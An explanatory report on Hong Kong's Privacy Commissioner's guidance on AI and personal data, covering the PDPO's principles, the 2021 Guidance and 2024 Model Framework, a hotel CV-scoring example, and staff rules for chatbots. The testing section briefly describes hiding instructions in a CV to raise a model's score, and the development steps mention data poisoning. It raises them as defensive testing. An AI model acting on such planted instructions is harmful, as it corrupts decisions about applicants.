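# Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner and its guidance on AI and personal data

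## The regulator, the privacy law and the 2021 guidance on ethical AI

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) is Hong Kong's privacy regulator, headed by Privacy Commissioner Ada Chung Lai-ling. It supervises compliance with the city's privacy law, the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO, Cap. 486), which covers both companies and government departments. Hong Kong has no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI), but organisations that build or use AI on people's data must obey the PDPO. Since August 2021, the PCPD has also issued a growing set of voluntary guidance for them.

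The PCPD has authority over an AI system only to the extent that the system processes personal data, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *AI as a digital asset Hong Kong*. Slides from the PCPD's *University Privacy Campaign 2016 2017* list three conditions for personal data: it relates directly or indirectly to a living individual, it is practicable to identify that individual from it, and it is in a form that is practicable to access or process. The law therefore covers a chatbot that looks up customers' bills, but not a model that predicts when a lift motor will fail. According to the slides, examination answers are generally not the students' personal data, because they do not refer to the students' personal information. On that reading, the PDPO may not apply to a marking tool that processes only unnamed answers.

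### Six principles, and who answers for them

The PDPO is technology-neutral, so the same six Data Protection Principles (DPPs), set out in Schedule 1, apply to paper files and neural networks. The middle column of the table below follows the summary in the PCPD's *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2021 (the 2021 Guidance). The examples are illustrative.

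| Principle | What the data user must do | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| DPP 1, collection | Collect only what is necessary for a lawful purpose related to its work, by fair means, and tell people the purpose and who may receive the data | An employer building a CV-screening model leaves out marital status, which has no bearing on the job |
| DPP 2, accuracy and retention | Take all practicable steps to keep data accurate, and keep it no longer than the purpose needs | A bank corrects outdated repayment records before a credit-scoring model uses them, and later erases them |
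| DPP 3, use | Obtain express and voluntary consent before any new, unrelated use | A shop that collected addresses for delivery asks its customers before training a model to guess their incomes |
| DPP 4, security | Take all practicable steps against unauthorised or accidental access, processing, erasure, loss or use | A telecoms company makes sure that its chatbot cannot show one customer another's account |
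| DPP 5, openness | Make its data policies, the kinds of data it holds and its main purposes available to the public | An insurer states in its privacy policy that it uses claims histories to detect fraud |
| DPP 6, access and correction | Respond to people who ask to see or correct their own data | A rejected loan applicant asks what data the lender's model used and points out a wrong salary figure |

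DPP 3 probably causes the most trouble for AI, since organisations often train models on data they first collected for another purpose. "Use" includes disclosing and transferring data, as the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026) makes clear, so an employee who pastes a customer's complaint into an outside chatbot has used that customer's data. DPP 6 provides for access and correction, which is narrower than a reader who knows European law might expect. It gives a rejected loan applicant no right to an explanation of the model's decision or to human review.

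All these duties fall on the *data user*, whoever controls the collection, holding, processing or use of the data. A *data processor*, according to the definition reproduced on the legal information site CLIC, processes personal data on behalf of someone else and not for any purpose of its own. If a retailer's customer-service chatbot runs on a vendor's servers, for example, the retailer is the data user. The vendor is a data processor if it handles the chats only to run the bot.

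The PDPO regulates the vendor indirectly, through duties on the retailer. Under DPP 2(3), the retailer must use a contract or other means to stop the vendor from keeping the chats longer than the processing requires. DPP 4(2), which the PCPD reprints in its handbook on the ordinance, imposes a similar duty for security, whether the vendor is in Hong Kong or abroad. The PCPD also explains that section 65(2) makes the retailer accountable for what the vendor does as its agent and with its authority. Processors are "not currently regulated directly", according to the legal directory Legal 500, which traces proposals to change this back to January 2020. Chung proposed the change again on 30 November 2026, according to *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件，特区政府拟设强制通报及罚款机制* (李, 2026).

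AI suppliers often want to train their own models on what their clients send them. A vendor that does this is processing the chats for its own purpose, so it no longer fits the definition of a data processor. If it controls that use, it becomes a data user and must meet all six DPPs. The retailer may also need its customers' consent under DPP 3, because it has passed on their data for a purpose they probably never heard of.

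### The guidance since 2021

The PCPD has published four main documents on AI for organisations, each for a different readership:

- August 2021: the 2021 Guidance, for organisations that develop and use AI, and now mainly for those that build their own models.
- June 2024: the PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework* (2024), or Model Framework, for organisations that obtain AI from suppliers.
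- March 2025: the "Checklist on Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI by Employees" (the Employee Checklist), for employers writing rules for their staff.
- August 2026: "Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI" (the Agentic AI Guidance), for organisations using AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision.

The PCPD also offers a leaflet on using chatbots safely and a 2025 toolkit on deepfakes for schools and parents.

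All of this guidance is voluntary, while the DPPs are binding. An organisation can decide not to set up an AI committee without contravening anything, but if it trains a model on customer records for an unrelated purpose without consent, it contravenes DPP 3 even if it has a committee. Following the advice does not give immunity either, since a notice in the 2021 Guidance states that the document is not an exhaustive guide to the law and does not affect the Commissioner's powers. Anyone applying the document has to separate legal duties from good practice, because the two often appear in the same list. Footnotes help with this in the part on preparing training data, where the items with a footnote to a DPP or to a section of the PDPO restate legal duties and most of the rest is good practice.

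### Values and principles

The PCPD based the 2021 Guidance largely on existing texts. The Guidance's three values come from the office's own Ethical Accountability Framework of October 2018. Much of the rest draws on a 2018 declaration on AI ethics and a 2020 resolution on accountability in AI, both adopted by the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of more than 130 data protection authorities. The PCPD had sponsored the resolution, as the law firm BCLP noted in *Hong Kong issues guidance on the use of AI*. The office also relied on the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, and Singapore's Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework (first edition 2019, second edition 2020).

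The first value is to be *respectful* of people's dignity, autonomy, rights, interests and reasonable expectations. The PCPD places four of its seven principles under it:

- Accountability: an organisation takes responsibility for what it does with AI and can justify it, and senior management takes part in assessing the risks.
- Human oversight: people stay involved to a degree that matches the risk, and can always intervene where the risk is high.
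- Transparency and interpretability: the organisation discloses prominently that it uses AI and tries to make the decisions easier to interpret. Interpretability here means how far a person can predict what will happen to the output when the input or the settings of the algorithm change.
- Data privacy: the organisation handles personal data in accordance with the PDPO.

Being *beneficial* means providing benefits to the people affected and the wider community, and preventing or minimising harm. This value has two principles. The first, beneficial AI, largely repeats the value. The second, reliability, robustness and security, means that the system should work as intended over its lifetime, cope with errors, resist attack and have a fallback for when it fails. The value of being *fair* has one principle, fairness, which requires a sound reason for any difference in how the organisation treats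 people or groups. The PCPD also wants fair procedures, including accessible ways for people to seek redress.

Only the data privacy principle simply restates the PDPO. Security overlaps with DPP 4 and transparency with DPP 5. Fairness and human oversight go well beyond the six DPPs, and on these the office is giving ethical advice that it could not enforce as such.

The European Commission proposed its AI regulation in April 2021, four months before the 2021 Guidance appeared. The PCPD said it chose guidance over legislation because there was no consensus yet on whether to regulate AI by law, or how far. It noted that some people in the United Kingdom wanted to remove the right to opt out of fully automated decisions, for the sake of innovation. In Hong Kong, it wrote, guidance on privacy-friendly and ethical practice "would facilitate innovation and the wider use of AI", and it tied this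 to the city's ambition to become a regional data hub. The office offered no evidence that organisations adopt AI faster, or more carefully, under guidance than under law. Its argument about consensus also became weaker when the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, but the PCPD chose guidance again that June.

### What a developer should do

Under the 2021 Guidance, an organisation that wants to build its own model starts with a written AI strategy and a governance committee. A senior executive leads the committee, which includes technical, legal, business and customer-service staff. The strategy sets out which uses of AI the organisation allows, and the PCPD suggests sorting them into green, amber and red. Green uses carry low risk and can go ahead without a stringent risk assessment. Red uses carry so much risk that the organisation forbids them. All other uses are amber,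 and the organisation decides whether they can go ahead based on a stringent assessment.

The PCPD leaves each organisation to set the boundaries and names no use that belongs in red. It contrasts personalised advertising, which may not affect people much, with credit assessment, which can prevent them from borrowing. Its examples of higher-risk uses are real-time identification by face, voice or gait; hiring, appraisal and dismissal; decisions on welfare or public services; and automated lending decisions based on creditworthiness. A green label would be hard to defend for any of these uses, and they may also need closer human oversight, up to a person keeping control of each decision.

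Development then runs through six steps.

1. Collecting data. The developer gathers an adequate but not excessive amount, lawfully, and checks what the original purpose of collection allows.
2. Preparing it. Staff label and clean the data, look into outliers and test for fairness before any training. If one group is under-represented, they can duplicate samples from it or delete samples from the majority. They record where the data came from, how they selected it, what uses it allows and where it is stored.
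3. Choosing the type of model and the algorithm. Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, may predict more accurately. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, may turn up new insights but can be harder to interpret.
4. Training the model, with safeguards against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to spoil the results.
5. Testing and tuning. The developer compares the model's decisions with those of people or of conventional software, and tries it on unseen data, edge cases and malicious input. It also checks that the same data gives the same result again.
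6. Putting the model into operation. The system keeps logs, and the organisation has a plan for suspending it quickly. A significant change in its function, in technology or in regulation calls for a new risk assessment, though a simple security patch usually does not. Internal auditors report to top management.

Steps 1 and 2 can conflict. The PCPD advises developers to discard personal characteristics that are irrelevant to the system's purpose, but without any record of sex or ethnicity, a developer will struggle to test whether the model treats people of different sexes or ethnicities fairly. A developer who keeps such data for testing should be ready to show that it is necessary for the test and to keep it separate from the training data.

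Once the system is running, the organisation should tell people about it in plain language. Where the system may affect them significantly, the PCPD recommends giving them ways to correct errors, ask for an explanation, request human intervention or opt out, "where possible". These recommendations go beyond DPP 6 and are voluntary. A company need not publish the signs of fraud that its detection system looks for, since customers could use them to evade detection.

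### Techniques that reduce exposure

The surest way to lower a model's privacy risk is to put less personal data into it, and the 2021 Guidance lists five techniques for doing so. The techniques differ in how they protect people and in whether the PDPO still applies.

Anonymised data has been processed so that nobody can identify an individual from it. It is therefore no longer personal data, and a developer can train on it for a new purpose without consent. This standard is hard to meet because a postcode, a birth date and a rare illness may together identify someone without a name. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names and other identifiers. A thief who steals only the coded file learns less, but anyone who holds the additional information linking the codes to people can reverse the process. The data therefore remains personal, and all six DPPs continue to apply.

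The PCPD concludes that synthetic data "should have no privacy risks" because it is artificial and relates to no real person. This is too confident. Developers commonly generate synthetic records with a model fitted to real ones, and the model can reproduce parts of those real records. A careful developer checks for close copies before treating the synthetic data as safe.

Differential privacy is a property of a data release that prevents an observer from telling whether any particular person's data is in the set. Developers usually achieve it by adding noise, meaning small random alterations. In the standard mathematical definition, a randomised procedure M has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs, P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S). When ε is 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at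 most about 10.5 per cent more likely. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

Federated learning trains models where the data is held. For example, several hospitals can each train a model on their own patients' records and send only the trained model to a central system, which combines the models into a shared one. This leaves no central database of patients for an attacker to steal. Each hospital still holds and uses personal data, so it must comply with the DPPs. The trained models can also contain traces of the patients' records, which is a reason to combine federated learning with differential privacy.

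### The checklist, and a claim to be first

An appendix to the 2021 Guidance contains a self-assessment checklist of 33 yes-or-no questions based on its advice, with a column for further action. Eight questions cover strategy and governance, four cover risk assessment and oversight, 15 cover development and management, and six cover communication. The checklist has no pass mark. A "yes" to the question about rigorous testing shows that the organisation believes it tested the model, and someone judging its compliance would want to see the test records.

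The 2021 Guidance has only a short passage on AI from third parties. It makes organisations that use such a system accountable for its decisions and for compliance with the PDPO, whoever built it. The Model Framework of 2024 covers third-party AI at length, and in its preface Chung called it "the first of its kind in the Asia-Pacific region". The claim holds only if it means the first framework from a privacy regulator devoted to organisations that buy AI. Singapore had published its general AI governance framework five years earlier, and its Personal Data Protection Commission issued advisory guidelines on personal data in AI recommendation and decision systems in March 2024, three months before the Model Framework.

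## How an organisation should buy, assess and run an AI system

The Model Framework applies when an organisation customises a purchased AI system with personal data, runs it on personal data, or both. Its advice falls into four parts: governance and purchase, risk, customisation and operation, and communication. This section applies them to an invented Hong Kong hotel group that receives 4,000 applications a year for front-desk jobs and wants a tool to read each CV and score it from 0 to 100. The tool runs on the supplier's cloud servers, some of which are in Singapore.

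### Governance and purchase

The group needs an AI strategy before it compares products. The PCPD advises top management to set out what the organisation will use AI for, which uses it forbids and who approves a purchase. The group might, for example, forbid software that infers personality from an applicant's face. It should be ready to revise the list of forbidden uses, since new risks and new safeguards can both change which uses are acceptable. The strategy also provides for an inventory of AI systems, which was not in the 2021 Guidance. The PCPD does not prescribe the inventory's contents, but a useful entry would give the tool's purpose, supplier, data, location and risk level, the manager responsible for it and the date of the next review.

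As in 2021, the PCPD recommends that a senior executive lead the AI committee, which should now report to the board. For organisations buying AI, it has added procurement staff and internal auditors to the members it suggested then. It also wants the committee to have authority across all divisions, which matters here because the human resources department wants the tool and someone outside that department has to be able to refuse it.

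The group then carries out due diligence on potential suppliers. It tells them which privacy, security and ethical requirements they must meet, and which international standards it expects them to follow. The PCPD names several, including ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, 27701 on personal data and 42001 on managing AI. A 42001 certificate shows that the supplier has a system for managing AI, but the group still has to test whether the tool scores hotel receptionists fairly. It should also ask where the training data came from, whether the supplier anonymised it as far as possible, and whether people reviewed the model's output during development.

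The contract then has to settle which party is the data user and which is the data processor. According to the PCPD, an organisation that chooses the types of personal data used to customise or operate a system is likely to be a data user. The PCPD gives the example of a supplier that only provides a platform, and decides neither the input nor the output, as a likely data processor. A CV-scoring supplier does not fit this example well, because its model largely determines the score.

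Section 2(12) of the Hong Kong Government's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (2022) gives a better test. A supplier that scores CVs solely for the group is not a data user, but it loses this exemption if it also uses the CVs for a purpose of its own, whatever the contract calls the supplier.

The PCPD provides no model clauses. For this purchase, a workable contract would cover at least these points:

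- The supplier uses the CVs only to score applicants for the group and does not train on them.
- It deletes CVs and scores on a fixed schedule and keeps them secure. The group must secure both by contract or other means, under DPP 2(3) and DPP 4(2).
- It names the places where it stores and processes data. The group must comply with the PDPO when it sends CVs to Singapore, and the PCPD advises it to check whether local law restricts sending the data back.
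- It gives recruiters enough information to interpret a score, helps with applicants' requests, and warns the group before it changes the model.

Only the supplier can provide much of this. The PCPD says that buyers "may consider requesting" explanations from the supplier, and suggests that they work closely with it when applicants ask technical questions. The supplier may refuse if the buyer is a small company with a standard subscription. The PCPD's general advice is to adopt its recommendations in proportion to the risk. This helps a company that uses AI for internal translation and can accept a vague answer, but it does not tell the hotel group what to do if the supplier of a high-risk tool will not explain its scores. The sensible response is to buy another tool, which the group can do cheaply only before it signs the contract.

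### Assessing the risk

A team from several departments assesses the tool during procurement, and again after any significant update. The team includes privacy staff and, where appropriate, consults people of different sexes, races and backgrounds who may notice biases others miss. The PCPD asks the team to consider how the law allows the data to be used, how much data the tool needs, how sensitive and accurate it is, and how securely it moves between systems. The team also estimates how likely each harm is, how severe it would be and how long it would last.

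The same software can carry different risks depending on how it is used. As in 2021, the PCPD ranks credit scoring as riskier than personalised advertising. It adds that a chatbot that answers customers directly is more likely to affect people significantly than a tool for internal translation. Its list of potentially higher-risk uses includes assessing job applicants and, since 2024, AI-assisted medical imaging and therapies.

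The guidance is less clear about when a use on the list becomes high risk. In one passage, the PCPD generally counts a system as high risk if its output may significantly affect people's rights, job prospects or access to services. In another, which gives job applicants as the example, the harm has to be highly likely in some instances, severe, long-lasting and impossible to mitigate adequately. The hotel group could use the second passage to argue that its safeguards keep the tool from being high risk. It would be safer to classify the tool by how a wrong score could harm an applicant, and to consider the safeguards afterwards. The PCPD gives no scoring method or numerical threshold, so the group has to write its own rule. It could, for example, treat any system able to end a person's application as high risk.

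### Choosing the level of human oversight

The risk level determines how closely people should supervise the system. The PCPD describes three arrangements:

- *Human-in-the-loop*, for high-risk systems: a person keeps control of each decision. A recruiter reads the CV, considers the score and decides.
- *Human-in-command*, for cases in between: the system runs while a person watches over it and intervenes when necessary. A manager might review the day's rejections and reverse those that look wrong.
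- *Human-out-of-the-loop*, for minimal or low risk: the system acts alone. It could send applicants an automatic acknowledgement.

For the hotel group, human-in-the-loop oversight has to cover rejections. If the tool picks the top 400 CVs and recruiters read only those, the group rejects 3,600 applicants without anyone reading their CVs. Reading all 4,000 at three minutes each would take 200 hours a year. The tool can still save time by sorting the CVs for recruiters and highlighting relevant experience.

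In 2021, the PCPD suggested human-in-command where the risk was not negligible *and* human-in-the-loop was not cost-effective or practicable. In 2024, it replaced "and" with "or". Read literally, the new wording lets an organisation choose the lighter human-in-command arrangement because of cost alone, even for a high-risk tool, and an organisation may be tempted to do so. That reading is hard to reconcile with the PCPD's plain advice that high-risk systems should have a human in the loop. The PCPD repeated this advice in August 2026 for agentic AI, to which the Model Framework also generally applies.

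A recruiter who approves every score adds no protection. The PCPD wants reviewers to understand the tool's limits, to be aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and to have the authority to overrule the tool. The group could count how often recruiters depart from the score. If they never do in 1,000 cases, either the tool is very good or the recruiters aren't really reviewing its scores. A second recruiter can grade a sample of the CVs without seeing the scores to find out which is true.

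### Trade-offs and the risk that remains

Safeguards can work against each other, and the PCPD gives four examples:

- *Accuracy against explainability.* A decision tree is easy to follow but often predicts less well than a neural network, whose workings are hard to interpret.
- *Accuracy against data minimisation.* More personal data may make a model more accurate and fairer, but the law forbids excessive collection.
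- *Explainability against security and privacy.* A detailed explanation may reveal personal data or help an attacker.
- *Accuracy against privacy-enhancing techniques.* Synthetic data or added noise protects people but can make the output worse.

The hotel group has good reason to prefer the more explainable tool, since a recruiter who does not understand a score cannot sensibly overrule it. The PCPD asks organisations to record such choices and their reasons. It also reminds them that they cannot trade off legal duties, so the group may weigh a small gain in accuracy against a clearer explanation, but it may not collect excessive data to make the tool more accurate.

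Some risk will remain, and the PCPD's test for accepting it became stricter in 2024. In 2021, the PCPD considered the remaining risk acceptable if it was as low as reasonably practicable and proportionate to the benefits. Under the PCPD's 2024 test, the organisation must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, but the potential benefits must also "significantly outweigh" the risk that remains. Suppose the tool lets the group answer applicants in one week instead of three, but sometimes gives a good candidate a low score. The group might have called that proportionate in 2021, but it would now have to show that the benefit is much larger than the harm.

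Other changes in the wording have the opposite effect. The 2021 test referred to benefits that the system *will* bring, whereas the 2024 test counts *potential* benefits. The PCPD also added the organisation to the parties whose benefits and harms an assessment should consider. The group can therefore weigh its own expected savings against the harm to applicants who lose a chance of a job, and the PCPD gives no common unit for comparing them. An honest assessment would list the benefits and harms to applicants separately from those to the group.

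### Preparing the data

The PCPD illustrates data minimisation with a fashion retailer that customises a chatbot to recommend clothes. The retailer may need the past purchases and browsing histories of different customer segments, but not customers' names, contact details or certain demographic characteristics. By the same reasoning, the hotel group's tool needs applicants' work experience, qualifications and languages, but not their names, photographs or home addresses. The group also should not ask for identity cards at this stage. *Can an employer collect copies of the identity cards of job applicants?*, on the legal information site CLIC, explains that an employer generally must not copy applicants' cards before they accept an offer.

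Removing a field such as sex does not always remove the information, because a model can learn to infer it from other details, such as the name of a girls' school on a CV. In a footnote, the PCPD suggests removing the influence of such proxies as well as the characteristics themselves. The PCPD also asks buyers to consider whether they need a large model. If a job requires fluent Cantonese and a willingness to work nights, two fixed rules can check both without training data.

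The supplier may offer to customise the tool with the group's past applications. The applicants sent their CVs to apply for a job, and improving software is arguably a new purpose, so under DPP 3 the group would need to get their consent or anonymise the CVs first.

The employer may also have deleted old applications. Under the PCPD's *Code of Practice on Human Resource Management* (2016), an employer should keep a rejected applicant's data for no more than two years, unless the applicant has expressly consented to longer or a continuing reason obliges the employer to keep it. This code carries more legal weight than the Model Framework because the Commissioner issued it under section 12 of the PDPO, and a court or the Administrative Appeals Board may consider a failure to follow its mandatory provisions when deciding whether an employer broke the law.

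Comparing job applications with data from other sources can trigger a PDPO rule that the Model Framework does not mention. The PDPO defines a *matching procedure* as an automated comparison of data on ten or more people with data collected about them for another purpose, where the result may be used against them. A tool that checks CVs against applicants' records in the hotels' loyalty scheme could meet this definition. The group would then generally need each applicant's consent or the Commissioner's approval.

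### Testing, and why fairness measures conflict

A holdout test shows whether a customised tool works on applications that were not used to customise it. Suppose the group has 2,000 properly anonymised applications. It uses 1,600 to customise the tool and keeps 400 for testing. If the tool matches experienced recruiters' decisions on 95 per cent of the 1,600 but only 70 per cent of the 400, it has overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of the first set that do not apply to the second. The PCPD notes that overfitting also makes a system more prone to attacks that expose the data used to customise it.

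Testers should also submit the same CV twice, try CVs with unusual careers, and hide instructions to the model in a CV to see whether the score rises. The PCPD also recommends checking the connections between the tool and the group's other systems, then running a trial with the staff who will use it.

The group must also choose a measure of fairness. The PCPD gives *demographic parity* and *equality of opportunity* as examples, and warns that certain measures are incompatible. Demographic parity means selecting the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity means giving qualified people the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. For example, groups A and B might each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B are qualified. In this example, the tool correctly identifies everyone who is qualified and ranks them first.

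| Shortlist | Share selected, A and B | Share of qualified people selected, A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 70 qualified people | 50% and 20% | 100% and 100% | No qualified person misses out, but selection rates differ |
| 35 from each group | 35% and 35% | 70% and 100% | 15 qualified people in A miss out, and 15 unqualified people in B get in |
| 50 from each group | 50% and 50% | 100% and 100% | Both measures hold, but 30 unqualified people get in |

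With 70 interview places, even a perfect tool cannot satisfy both measures without passing over qualified people. Raising the number to 100 makes this possible but adds 30 interviews. The group should therefore decide the length of the shortlist and the measure together. It should also ask who decided which people were "qualified". If those judgements come from past hiring decisions, the test will include any bias in them.

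The PCPD lets the organisation choose a fairness measure to suit the context and sets no maximum gap between groups. Hong Kong's anti-discrimination ordinances on sex, race, disability and family status apply separately, so the organisation needs advice on this choice from a lawyer as well as a statistician.

### Running the tool

A tool that passed its tests in January may fail them by December because of *model drift*, a decline in performance as conditions change. The input can change, for example when applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots and the CVs begin to sound alike. The job can also change. If the hotels install self-service check-in, the experience that used to predict a good receptionist may matter less. The PCPD recommends monitoring for drift and correcting it, for example by re-training the model, with the supplier's help where necessary. High-risk systems need more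 frequent review. The PCPD again sets no interval, but the group could retest the tool every quarter and after each change by the supplier.

To make these reviews possible, the group would want to log the model version, the score, the main factors behind it, and the recruiter's decision for each application. Since the logs contain personal data, the group should restrict access to them and anonymise or erase them in time. Keeping a score in a log for five years would defeat the two-year limit on keeping the CV.

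The group also needs a plan for when something goes wrong. Imagine that an update by the supplier leaves the tool unable to read CVs in Chinese, so that it scores them all near zero. The PCPD's suggested AI incident response plan has six elements, which would work like this:

1. Define an incident. The group has decided in advance that wrongly scoring a whole class of applicants counts as one.
2. Monitor. A weekly check shows that the average score for CVs in Chinese has collapsed.
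3. Report. A recruiter notifies the person responsible, using a channel that applicants and business partners can use too.
4. Contain. A named member of staff switches the tool off and disconnects it from other systems, and recruiters go back to reading CVs unaided. The group informs affected applicants and the relevant regulators as soon as practicable.
5. Investigate. The group and the supplier find and repair the fault. The tool stays off until they confirm that they have minimised the risk of further harm.
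6. Recover. The group records what it learned and changes its procedures, perhaps by requiring notice of every update.

If CVs have also leaked, the group starts its data breach plan at the same time. Internal audits check whether staff follow all these procedures.

### Telling applicants

The legal duties begin with the job advertisement or online form where applicants first encounter the system. The PCPD's *Code of Practice on Human Resource Management Compliance Guide for Employers* says that an advertisement asking for CVs should identify the employer or its recruitment agency. The table separates what the PDPO requires of the hotel group from what the PCPD recommends.

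| What the group does | Status |
|---|---|
| On or before collecting a CV, states why it wants the data, what kinds of outside parties may receive it, and whether applicants have to supply it | Must (DPP 1) |
| Before first using the data, tells applicants that they can request access and correction, and whom to contact | Must (DPP 1) |
| Makes its policies and practices on personal data available | Must (DPP 5) |
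| Responds to requests for access and correction | Must (DPP 6 and sections 18 and 22), subject to exemptions |
| Discloses prominently that it uses AI, unless this is obvious | Should |
| Describes the tool's benefits, limits and effects, and the results of the risk assessment | Should, unless this would reveal commercial secrets |
| Provides ways to give feedback, ask for an explanation or request human intervention | Should, to the extent possible |
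| Lets applicants opt out of the AI system | Should carefully consider |

One point falls between the two categories. The PCPD gives "facilitating automated decision-making" as an example of a purpose that an organisation must communicate. Yet the PCPD's employment code allows employers to state purposes in general terms, and its own sample wording speaks only of assessing candidates' suitability for a vacancy. An employer could argue that this wording already covers scoring by AI. Naming the tool avoids the argument and takes little space:

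> We use software from an outside supplier to score applications for this job. The supplier receives your CV for this purpose only. A recruiter reads every application before we reject it. You can ask us to explain your score or to review the decision.

The group should publish this only if every sentence is true, including the one about the recruiter.

The PCPD recommends explaining the roles of AI and people in a decision, how the system used personal data and why that data was relevant, and the main factors behind both the system's decisions in general and the individual decision. A rejected applicant might learn that the tool gives most weight to hotel experience and languages, that their score was low because the CV listed neither, and that a recruiter agreed. If the group cannot explain a decision, it should say so openly.

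Applicants may have a legal right to obtain the score itself. The PDPO's definition of data includes expressions of opinion, so a score stored under a person's name is probably personal data that they can request. An exemption in section 55 can delay access during some selection processes. The right would cover the recorded score, but not an explanation that the group never wrote down.

The PCPD has become more cautious about recommending that organisations let people opt out. In 2021, it advised them to offer an opt-out where possible; under the Model Framework, they need only consider carefully whether to offer one. Offering one would take the hotel group little extra work, because a recruiter reads every CV anyway, but the group would have to make sure that applications without a score are not put last.

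## Writing rules for staff who use generative AI and for AI agents

Even when an organisation chooses and tests its AI systems carefully, its staff may use a chatbot that nobody approved. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, often requires only a browser and a free account. HKFP's *Over 90% of Hong Kong organisations use AI tools* (2026) reports a survey of 800 Hong Kong organisations, in which employees at almost half had used unauthorised AI tools. In a newspaper column, the PCPD (2025) cited a trade union study which found that nearly 70 per cent of employees did not regularly or proactively tell their employers that they used generative AI. Many employers had not written any rules on its use, so these figures do not show how many people broke one.

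The main danger is what staff type into chatbots. The PCPD warned in *Fostering AI Security* (2025) that chatbots may store some or all of the prompts and files they receive to train the underlying models. In 2023, employees of a large Korean technology company entered confidential source code into a chatbot, and the code leaked. If an employee in Hong Kong enters personal data into a chatbot in the course of their work, section 65(1) of the PDPO generally treats this as the employer's act too, even if the employer did not know. The employer has a defence in legal proceedings if it took practicable steps to prevent the act, and clear written rules help to prove that it did.

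The three-page Employee Checklist lists the topics that rules for staff use of generative AI should cover and leaves each employer to set the rules. The PCPD considers a blanket ban on generative AI a poor solution. A ban would probably drive some staff to use chatbots on their own phones, where the employer cannot see what they enter.

### What the employer has to decide

An employer first decides which tools the policy permits, for which tasks, and which staff it covers. The tools can be public or internal, and the tasks might include drafting, summarising or making images. In *PCPD’s Checklist on Use of GenAI at Work* (2025), the lawyer Pádraig Walsh advises naming the exact version of each tool, noting that a commercially licensed version may protect privacy better than the public one. A policy that permits "ChatGPT" would cover both versions.

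The part on personal data covers inputs and outputs. The employer specifies the types and amounts of information that staff may enter, including whether they may enter personal data. The Employee Checklist does not specify whether they should be allowed to, but Wynna Wong reports in *Less than 30% of Hong Kong organisations have AI guidelines for staff* that Chung has urged companies to keep sensitive data out of such tools as much as possible. For outputs, the policy states what staff may use them for, and whether, when and how to anonymise any personal data before using it again. Staff store and delete outputs under the organisation's existing policies. Outputs are easy to overlook when deleting data. For example, deleting a customer's complaint does not delete a chatbot's summary of it, which is another copy of the customer's data.

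The policy should also forbid unlawful or harmful uses. It should make employees responsible for checking that outputs are accurate and for correcting and reporting biased or discriminatory results. The employer decides when and how staff label AI-generated material. Readers would learn little from a label on every email in which a chatbot corrected the grammar, but a client may well want to know that a chatbot drafted a report.

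For security, the employer decides who may use generative AI and on which devices. The PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Publishes (1) Checklist on Guidelines* (2025) gives the example of limiting access to trained staff who need the tool and have permission. Staff should use strong, unique passwords with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code, according to Joanne Wong's slides, *PCPD’s Checklist on Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI by Employees* (2025). In a September column, the PCPD (2025) also suggested turning off the saving of chats and the sharing of prompts with the provider. Staff report AI incidents under the organisation's incident response plan. Entering personal data without authorisation counts as an incident, so an employee should report it even if nothing has leaked.

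Finally, the policy states the possible consequences of breaking it. The PCPD does not suggest a scale of penalties. Staff who could be dismissed for any mistake may report none, so it makes sense to treat prompt reports leniently and punish concealment more severely.

The Employee Checklist also has four tips on supporting staff:

- Communicate the policy regularly, and tell staff promptly when it changes.
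- Train them in what the tools can and cannot do, and encourage them to read the tools' privacy policies and terms of use.
- Set up a support team for technical problems and questions about the policy. In a small company, this may be one person.
- Give staff a way to send feedback. If several people ask for a tool that summarises long documents, the employer can approve one before they find their own.

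### A small accounting firm writes its rules

Accountants handle the kind of data that should worry an employer, and most of them already use generative AI. Chung's *Harnessing AI in accounting* cites a finding that 88 per cent of accounting and finance respondents in Hong Kong used it at work in 2025. The Accountant reports that 65 per cent of the Hong Kong users in a CPA Australia survey relied mainly on third-party tools, for specific tasks or only occasionally.

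Imagine an accounting firm with 12 staff and a single rule: "Use AI responsibly." An assistant pastes a client's tax file into a free public chatbot and asks for a covering letter. The file contains the client's identity card number, salary and rental income. She checks the letter carefully before sending it, so she believes that she has followed the rule. The firm could replace it with these clauses:

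| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Tool | Use only the firm's business account with the approved chatbot, on a firm laptop. Do not use any other chatbot for work. |
| Data | Never enter a client's documents or any detail that could identify a client, even in the approved chatbot. Use invented names and figures. |
| Reviewer | The manager responsible for the client checks every figure and legal reference against its source before a draft leaves the firm. |
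| Reporting | If client data enters any chatbot, phone the office manager immediately. Keep a record of what you entered. |

The data clause would have stopped the assistant most directly, because it forbids pasting the file into any chatbot. The tool clause alone would have kept her off the public chatbot but let her paste the file into the approved one. The manager's review comes too late to prevent disclosure, although it could catch a wrong figure in the letter. Reporting also comes afterwards, but it gives the firm a chance to ask the provider to delete the file and to decide whether to notify the client.

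These clauses only work if staff know them and have a practical alternative, such as a letter template with blanks for the client's details. Chung lists processing statements and contracts to reconcile accounts among the benefits of AI for accountants, but the firm's data clause rules most of that out. If the firm wants these benefits, it should first assess a business tool and settle the contract terms on training, retention and security, then amend the clause.

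### When the tool can act

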